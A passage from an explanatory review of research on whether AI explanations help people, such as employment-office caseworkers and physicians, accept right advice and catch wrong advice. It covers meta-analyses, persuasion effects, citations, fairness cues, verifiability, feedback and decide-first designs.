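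Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which showed that the true effect in another, similar study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. With a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations could make people about 6 points less accurate in one setting and about 7 points more accurate in another. Haag's results varied less, and removing 5 unusual results out of 68 eliminated most of the variation. Still, an office can't predict from an average near zero how explanations would affect its own caseworkers' decisions.

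### Do people and AI do better together?

The hardest test for people working with AI is whether they do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of person or AI alone by 0.23. In decision tasks, where people chose among given options, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.27.

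Much depends on who is better at the task. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same AI accuracy and the same screen design for different tasks, shows how this happens:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
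| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people identifying birds knew when to overrule it. The people reading hotel reviews were only slightly more accurate than chance, and overruling the AI left them 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

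This is a problem for public offices that buy a model because it predicts better than their staff. The more the model outperforms the caseworkers, the less likely they are to know when it is wrong, and the more they need help. Explanations are supposed to provide that help, but in this meta-analysis they made no significant difference to how people with AI performed compared with people alone, or with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The average loss in the second comparison was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

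That advice may go too far. These figures compare experiments that differ in many other ways, such as the task, the participants and the quality of the AI. A benefit in some settings may also cancel out harm in others. Haag's estimate, which is close to zero, is better evidence about explanations because it directly compares explained with unexplained AI advice.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, mainly language models. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the figures, and people check small samples. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. But for the 171 effects where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, so more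 capable AI has not yet removed the problem.

Here the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is the most encouraging recent result for explanations, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because experiments with explanations may also have used better models or tasks that suited AI better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and ask for controlled experiments. They did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Their data also include tasks such as writing, where an explanation may work quite differently than it does for a yes-or-no decision.

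### How far the evidence reaches

Alufaisan's participants were members of the public who spent a median of 18 minutes judging strangers and received four dollars. A caseworker knows the local labour market, can talk to the jobseeker, and may use the same system for years. An 18-minute session cannot show whether she would learn what the system's explanations usually miss or stop reading them after a month.

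Professionals do not clearly benefit more, at least in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affect the performance of clinicians using AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six, and got worse in two. This count ignores the size of the studies and of their effects, but it is consistent with the small, variable effect in the meta-analyses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses an experiment with expert dermatologists, for whom explained advice was no better than unexplained advice. Combining independent judgments from people and the AI raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points. Doctors reading images do different work from caseworkers interviewing clients, so studies of officials are still needed.

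Newer explanations may work better because developers can now train language models to write explanations that help people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2% of the time with only the text, which is no better than guessing, and 63.8% of the time with explanations from a model trained using data about human decisions.

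That 13.6-point gain was measured against having no AI, so it can't be compared directly with Haag's 0.09. The experiment also included five other kinds of explanation, which are better evidence of what ordinary explanations do. All five raised people's accuracy on human-written texts from 55% to between 60% and 63%, but none brought accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%. An explanation's effect depended on how its author had been trained, which may explain some of the disagreement between experiments.

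The same researchers also had a language model take the participants' place. With explanations produced without this training, the model was right 76.4% of the time, while people's accuracy was close to chance. So in the tests of self-explanations that used other language models as observers, an explanation that helped the observer predict an answer may do little for a caseworker.

Nearly all of this research measures little besides accuracy. Haag notes that it leaves out how long people take, how much mental effort they make, and what they learn over the long term. If explanations added two minutes to each of the Estonian counsellors' 20-minute appointments, a gain of half a point in accuracy might not be worth it. Similarly, in medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies and finds that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what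 happened to patients.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If one caseworker wrongly refuses support to 20 people in 100, and another wrongly gives it to 20 in 100 who would have found work anyway, both are 80% accurate. The second has wasted places, but the first has left 20 people without help they needed. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about rare but very serious errors, and suggest measures that weight each kind of error separately. An explanation that prevented a few serious mistakes could be worth having even if average accuracy stayed the same.

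There is even less evidence about interpretable models. Most of the studies Haag included used post hoc explanations, so they can't show whether caseworkers would do better with a points table, as one might hope from Rudin's argument. Haag also left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task. Explanations may be more useful for learning than for the decision at hand, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* links them to better results when people also find out whether they were right.

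An office could test explanations on its own decisions by using old files with known answers. All its caseworkers would see the recommendation for every file, and the explanation for a random half of the files. The office should then report a and b separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in b from 45% to 35%, it would need about 375 wrong recommendations in each half. If one recommendation in five is wrong, that means nearly 3,800 files in total. This is almost two years of cases for an office that scores 2,000 people a year, so several offices would probably have to run the test together.

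## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong advice?

Suppose the office's language model recommends no intensive support for a woman whose only employer has just closed. The caseworker correctly suspects that the woman will struggle to find work. But the model's explanation cites eleven years of unbroken work and a good vocational qualification. Both facts are true, and the caseworker drops her objection. If she had seen the recommendation without the explanation, she might have offered the woman a place in intensive support.

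A person using AI advice can't compare the explanation with the model's calculation, so she judges it by other signs, such as whether it sounds sensible or cites a source. An explanation can have these signs even when the advice is wrong. Researchers have studied several of them separately.

### Reasons in plain words

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. They recruited 320 people online. Half used census records to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold, and the other half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the others also saw the model's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive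 style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more persuasive wording did not make people follow the model more often or decide less accurately. People followed the model most often when its reasons were neutral, significantly more than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). Persuasive reasons had a slightly smaller effect that was not quite significant, and the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

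A plain statement of reasons was enough to make people follow the model more, but it didn't make them more accurate, even though the model was right about 70% of the time. Marusich and colleagues looked into why in an analysis they had not planned in advance. People who saw only predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations narrowed that gap, because reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. For example, if people follow an extra 3% of the right predictions and an extra 7% of the wrong ones, then in 100 cases they gain 2.1 correct decisions (70 × 0.03) and lose 2.1 (30 × 0.07).

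Persuasive reasons may also have made people less likely to outperform the model. About 30% of the people who saw a bare prediction or neutral reasons were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive reasons, though this difference could be due to chance. People who read the extremely persuasive text also took much longer to answer after the full text had appeared.

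Another study, by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, found that explanations made decisions worse. People reviewing proposed innovations deferred more to wrong AI decisions when those decisions came with explanations than when they didn't, according to APH Networks' news report *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

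*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined whether cited sources, which readers appear to be able to check, protect people from wrong advice. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system whose language model uses passages retrieved from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

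Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on how they had judged the passages:

| Physician's view of the cited passages | CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
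| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues point out that when CORA was wrong, no passage can have established its answer. They suggest that a passage may be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A language model in the employment office could likewise cite a real paragraph of the office's guidelines on jobseekers over 50. The caseworker would recognise the paragraph and might not notice that it leaves open whether this man should get a place.

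The physicians' judgments of the passages may also partly reflect their trust in CORA. They rated the passages after seeing its answer, so those who already found a wrong answer attractive may have read the passages generously. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations or include a group without any. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues cite other research in which even randomly selected citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers. That suggests citations have some effect of their own, although people who say they trust an answer don't always act on it.

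### Reasons that look fair

An official may also accept wrong advice because the reasons for it look unprejudiced. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, 8 of which were right. The 6 errors all followed a gender stereotype, with the AI labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

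A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw a feature attribution, with the most important words highlighted, from one of two models. The researchers had trained these models to give the same answers for these biographies but use different words. One used only words related to the jobs, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used only words that predict a person's gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". Both models were simple enough for the highlighting to show accurately which words they relied on, so the two groups saw the same errors with different but accurate explanations.

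Participants rated the model with job-related words as fairer, giving it an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the other model. They also overrode it 4.5 percentage points less often, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary published by the University of Texas. Among people who saw explanations, those who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest.

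People who distrusted the AI overrode more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones, in about the same proportion. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% when explanations highlighted job-related words and 58.0% when they highlighted gendered words. These differences were not significant.

The highlighted words did change which recommendations people rejected. People who saw gendered words more often overrode the AI when it recommended "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher. Job-related words looked sensible but made a stereotyped error harder to catch, as people who saw them corrected the AI less often when it called a male teacher a professor than people who saw no explanation did (p = 0.011).

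This also affected how errors were split between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the male ones. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to about 10, while highlighting job-related words widened it. Gallaga quotes De-Arteaga as saying the explanations don't lead to "better quality decisions or fairer decisions". That is a little too strong, because a smaller gap is one reasonable meaning of "fairer". But participants narrowed the gap by making different mistakes, and they got no better at finding the AI's mistakes. If the AI's recommendations for women had all been right, the same suspicion would have made decisions about women worse.

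Suppose the employment office removes sex from its model. The caseworker's list for a woman now shows part-time work and a gap in employment, which both seem fair to consider. If the model underestimates the risk of women who have worked part-time, the list doesn't show this. The caseworker would need separate error rates for women and men. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, suggests that explanations about fairness can help, so the problem may be with lists of factors rather than with all explanations.

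### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can also make people feel they understand the system, which may lead them to check its advice either more or less carefully. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that the recommendations people saw were right only half the time. Participants never learned how well they were doing.

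Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning had been, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues compared these ratings with the number of times each person had abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per person on average. Their statistical model divides the link between feeling that the AI was transparent and making these harmful switches into three parts:

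- −0.255 directly, meaning that people who felt they understood the AI made fewer harmful switches if their trust and their view of its responsibility were the same;
- +0.211 through trust in its competence;
- +0.217 through treating it as responsible for the outcome.

The total is +0.173. People who felt they understood the AI may have been a little more critical of it, but they also trusted it more and felt it bore more of the responsibility. Together, the added trust and the shift in responsibility outweighed any benefit from being more critical.

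Matschak and colleagues emphasise that trust and responsibility did not significantly predict helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. However, the total link between the feeling of transparency and helpful switches was +0.174, nearly identical to the link for harmful ones. The simplest reading is that people who felt they understood the AI followed it more often whether it was right or wrong, as people given neutral reasons did in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

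The evidence that the explanations *caused* this is weak. Participants were randomly assigned to see explanations, but not to trust the AI. The survey also came after the task, so people who had switched to the AI's answer several times may have called it competent to justify switching. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how trusting people behave than of whether explanations increase trust.

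Other findings do connect explanations, trust and error. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that contained no information about the system produced about as much trust as real ones. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), where every explanation supported the AI's answer even when it was wrong, people who trusted the AI more performed worse. A credible explanation can persuade readers to accept a wrong answer that a poor explanation might have led them to question. An office that improves how its explanations read without improving the recommendations may therefore remove a useful warning.

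The shift in responsibility could matter more in a public office than in a task about car prices, where mistakes had no consequences for participants. A caseworker who signs the decision may check more carefully because she has to answer for it. But she may also feel safer because she can point to the system's reasons in the file if the decision turns out badly.

### Wrong explanations of right advice

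An incorrect explanation can harm people's decisions even when the AI's recommendation is right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified birds with an AI's help. Deliberately incorrect explanations made those who received them less accurate, particularly non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, incorrect written explanations made people less accurate while they had the AI's help and worse at the task when they later worked alone.

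Incorrect explanations can mislead people even when the advice is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, call this the misinformation effect of explanations. They found it in a study of 160 people, and it lasted after the AI's help had ended. People seem to treat an explanation as a lesson in how to do the task. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even though the advice was accurate, and named this the "XAI halo effect".

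For example, the office's model might rightly recommend support for the warehouse worker but explain that former warehouse staff hardly ever find work again. The caseworker offers him the place. A month later the system is down, and she gives the last place to another warehouse worker because she remembers that explanation. This second man has a forklift licence and two job interviews that week, and would have managed without help. Someone who checked only the system's recommendations would miss this mistake, because the recommendation that led to it was correct.

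### Would faithful explanations prevent this?

Explanations that accurately reflect how a model reached its answer would mostly not stop people from accepting wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues highlighted the words their models actually used, and people still accepted errors. Marusich and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o's reasons were faithful, but their participants had no way to tell, so unfaithful reasons would have persuaded them as well as faithful ones. CORA may have based a wrong answer on exactly the passage it cited, in which case the citation would accurately show the source of a wrong answer.

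A faithful explanation can still mislead. An explanation that gets a bird's markings wrong may correctly describe a model that has learned to look for the wrong markings. The hospital model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk is a more serious case. A faithful explanation would show a doctor that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A specialist might be alarmed by this, but a trainee might come to believe that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous.

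Even a faithful explanation can lead someone to accept wrong advice. An unfaithful one is needed only to hide something the reader would have objected to. Schoeffer and colleagues cite other researchers who built misleading explanations by replacing sensitive facts with innocent-looking ones correlated with them. If the office's model used sex and the list showed part-time work instead, the caseworker would lose a reason to object that a faithful list would have given her. Checking that explanations are faithful protects her against this concealment, but not against good reasons for a bad recommendation, because a faithful explanation matches the model even when the model is wrong.

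### When it is reasonable to rely more

Much of this behaviour may be sensible. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will usually do better, whatever their reason for following it. Alufaisan and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of the accuracy of the people it was helping.

Suppose the office's model is right in 80 cases out of 100, the caseworker alone is right in 65, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 41 cases, of which the model is right in 28 (0.80 × 0.35) and she is right in 13 (0.20 × 0.65). Unless she knows something particular about the case, she should follow the model whenever they disagree. An explanation that persuades her to do so will improve her results even if she learns nothing from it.

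The physicians' results support this argument more than the alarming figures suggest. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher than the 82.6% they achieved with its help if they had always copied its answers. When they disagreed with CORA and saw no support in the citations, they kept 23 of their 25 right answers but also 33 of their 50 wrong ones. They ended up with 40 right answers in those 75 cases, whereas following CORA every time would have produced 50.

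Still, an explanation is a reason to rely *more* on a recommendation only if such explanations accompany right advice more often than wrong advice. The citations met this test to a modest degree. In the disagreements shown in the table, physicians saw support in 71% of cases when CORA was right (121 of 171) and 48% when it was wrong (23 of 48). Seeing support should therefore have raised the odds that CORA was right from about 3.6 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1. This evidence is useful, but a physician whose first answer was right would still need to read the passage closely.

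A language model that writes equally sensible reasons for every answer fails the test completely. If the caseworker relies on the model more after reading its reasons, her decisions may still improve, but only because she had trusted it too little before. A note on her screen showing how often the model is right could have corrected that without making its worst recommendations look as well reasoned as its best.

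Relying more on an AI also doesn't help when the AI is no better than the person. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), telling people how an AI behaved often improved their accuracy, partly because they then relied on it more. It did not help on a task where people were already about 90% accurate and the AI was considerably worse. When recommendations are right half the time, as in the car experiment, following more of them at random does not improve accuracy. A model that is accurate on average can also do badly for a particular group, such as the jobseekers whose foreign certificates the software ignores.

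The argument is weakest when the caseworker has information the model lacks. If a jobseeker tells her that he has a signed contract, the model's 80% record no longer applies to his case, because its predictions were made without information about contracts. Her judgment is most valuable in cases like this, but she could still abandon it after reading a list of true reasons for the model's advice.

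Whether more reliance is reasonable also depends on why the office has a caseworker review recommendations. If it wants only the highest average accuracy, and the model is better than she is, she should nearly always agree with it, and the office may not need her for this decision. If she is there to provide human oversight, her agreement adds little in the 80 cases where the model is right. She is useful mainly for catching its errors in the other 20, so an explanation that makes her more likely to agree in all 100 reduces oversight.

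## When do explanations help people catch errors?

To catch a wrong recommendation, an official needs a way to check it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only when they provide one. Checking the answer with the explanation has to take less effort than working it out from scratch.

Their main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether to believe an AI's answer that there is a way out. With no explanation, she can trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

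An AI that is usually wrong is still useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose an AI that identifies photographs is right 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she can always recognise when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so she is right in 82% of cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where they did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 tasks, the explanations did not allow verification, and people with AI did not outperform both. In the other three, people with AI outperformed both, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld were classifying experiments that were already published, so the pattern is stronger evidence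 that their theory fits existing results than that it can predict new ones.

If explanations help by letting people check the AI's answer, then for a single decision it matters little whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached that answer. A route through a maze is just as easy to check if a different program drew it. A list of a large model's weights is perfectly faithful, but a reader can't use it to check the answer.

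### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

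In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers and made them more accurate. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

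Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort rather than an unavoidable bias. We can roughly calculate how that choice might look to our caseworker. Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, checking always reveals any error, working out a case from scratch takes 30 minutes, and she would give up two hours to avoid a wrong decision.

- Accepting every recommendation costs her the equivalent of 24 minutes per case (0.2 × 120).
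- Working out every case herself costs 30 minutes.
- Checking each explanation for 5 minutes, and working out only the cases that fail, costs 11 minutes (5 + 0.2 × 30).

If the check takes 20 minutes, the last option comes to 26 minutes, and accepting everything again has the lowest total. An Estonian counsellor with 20 minutes per client would have no time for such a check.

### What a caseworker can check

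Nobody can verify today whether a man will still be out of work in a year, and even when a 72% estimate is sound, either outcome is possible. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge people's reliance on AI by whether they follow the judgment more likely to be right, their own or the AI's, instead of by the outcome.

A caseworker cannot check a forecast just by reading a list of factors, because the forecast can be wrong even when the factors look sensible. Odd factors do not prove the forecast wrong either, so when she sees them she still has to work out the case herself.

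However, officials can check some of the information behind a forecast. The explanation helped the caseworker find the man's foreign certificate because it picked out of a long file an entry, "no vocational qualification", that she could check by asking him one question. The theory therefore suggests that explanations will help officials more with errors in the data than with errors in the model's predictions, but the maze experiments did not test this.

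### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Questions from the American law school admission test are more like mazes than forecasts, because the right answer follows from the text. Bansal and colleagues used these questions and found that explanations gave no benefit beyond the AI's answers alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues got a very different result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

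| What students saw with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| A probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| A human expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who saw the language model's explanations scored above the AI's 60%. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the AI's answers. Following right answers more often accounted for 16 of those points, and correcting wrong ones more often accounted for 8. If the explanations had only made students more likely to agree with the AI, students would have corrected fewer of its wrong answers (last column). The students with explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. With 20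 students in each group, the true effect could also be much smaller or larger.

It may have helped that the explanations covered all four options. Cohen and colleagues asked the model for a sentence or two on each, so students could compare the AI's answer with the alternatives. Fok and Weld had predicted something similar for mazes. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't help much, but the shortest routes to all three should. Cohen and colleagues did not test explanations of the chosen answer alone, so the benefit of covering every option remains a guess.

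In another experiment, 100 students looked for the missing picture in a visual pattern. Those without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Students who saw the AI's probabilities scored highest, but nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected the fewest errors, 16.2%, though the difference could be due to chance. In a study of 27 students solving such puzzles, explanations increased confidence but not accuracy.

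Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers have to translate a verbal account of a picture back into shapes, but don't have to translate an account of an argument. That would fit the maze results, where people benefited from a highlighted route but not from written directions. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the form of the explanation may not be the only reason the results differed.

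### Evidence about the case

An office could also show people the evidence behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight public claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, people chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used. About a third also read an explanation of the verdict, and another third read one of the AI's uncertainty.

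Participants reported using the documents in 68% of decisions, more than anything else. All but three participants opened at least one. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people clicked at most 28% of the time. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, and the explanations did not significantly change this.

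Since everyone had the documents, the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. It suggests that explanations can replace some checking. Among people with no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. The documents were also harder to judge than they looked. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

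Explanations that add no evidence may only make people agree with the AI more. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. Their multi-modal AI combined two kinds of information, photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when they saw only the AI's combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when they also saw a separate verdict from each kind of information.

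The gain came from people following correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). They did not catch more of the AI's errors with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The best group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better to copy the AI. Mishra and colleagues connect this with Fok and Weld's theory, because the explanations in their study described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car.

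When the AI's separate verdicts agreed, people who could see this caught only 25.0% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the combined verdict. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they were not fully independent opinions.

### Finding out whether the advice was right

People might learn to spot wrong advice if they received outcome feedback, which means being told the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 studies in Vaccaro's 2024 meta-analysis provided it, according to Berger and colleagues in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (revised August 2026).

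People who had both explanations and feedback outperformed the better of person or AI alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations. This gain is uncertain, because it rests on 24 results and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. People who had explanations but no feedback fell short of the same benchmark by 0.31, based on 148 results with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. In experiments without explanations, feedback had no clear link to performance.

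These figures are correlational. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Bansal and colleagues, for example, deliberately used an AI about as accurate as their participants, which makes it easier for a person and the AI together to outperform either alone. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other features of the studies included and found an effect in the same direction each time, but only an experiment could show whether feedback caused the improvement.

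In two of the ten studies, Alufaisan's and Bansal's, all participants received feedback, but their decisions were no more accurate with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Feedback evidently doesn't make every explanation useful, at least within a single session.

An employment office would struggle to give caseworkers good feedback. A caseworker would have to wait a year to learn whether the man found work, and by then she would have seen hundreds of other people. If he received intensive support and found a job, that wouldn't show that the 72% was too high, because the support may have worked. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. The office could instead let caseworkers practise on old files of people who had received no intensive support, and reveal what happened to each person straight after the caseworker's decision.

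### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, change the task so that people have to think before they accept advice. A common one makes the person commit to a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used this design for a task much like our caseworker's. Their 283 participants read university students' records and predicted who would drop out, so that extra support could go to those who needed it. Their first decisions were right 65.5% of the time and their final ones 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%. When the AI's prediction differed from theirs, participants switched to it in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong.

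Deciding first did not make people study the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to test attention, and 87% of those who saw it failed to follow it. People spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Text explanations took about four times as long as a bare recommendation and made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. But among people with no experience of AI who saw text explanations, 73% switched when the AI was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right.

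The longer people spent on their first decision, the less likely they were to abandon it. This could lead people to keep wrong first answers as well as right ones. All the participants in this analysis decided first, so it can't show what effect deciding first had.

Other evidence about having people decide before they see the AI's advice is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing functions also make people less likely to follow correct advice. People often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Deciding first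 also takes as long as a full assessment, so the caseworker can't use the system to save time on easy cases.

A stricter version never shows the caseworker the AI's recommendation. She and the AI judge each case separately, and a second caseworker decides if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* estimates, from decisions recorded in ten earlier datasets, that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice. The second caseworker would have to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. In an office that scores 2,000 people a year, that is 440 to 980 extra assessments.

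The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, this procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. If the first caseworker makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks at the case again, and if the two disagree, the second caseworker often sides with the AI. The design is therefore an odd choice for an office that employs caseworkers mainly to catch the AI's errors.

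### The case for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed that systems present the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, an approach known as evaluative AI. For the warehouse worker, the screen would show that his three years of unbroken work suggest he will manage alone, while his age and missing qualification suggest he won't. The caseworker would then have to weigh the evidence herself.

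In two experiments reported in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who used such a system were more accurate and overrelied less than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, though they underrelied slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its system showed evidence only on request, and participants made little use of it.

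In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that accuracy doesn't capture. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. (The earlier experiments had found no extra time.) Accuracy was about the same in every group, but recommendations made people say "yes" on weaker evidence, and adding an explanation lowered their standard further. People who explored evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI.

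The measure they used comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how much evidence she wants before saying "yes":

- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- evidence threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

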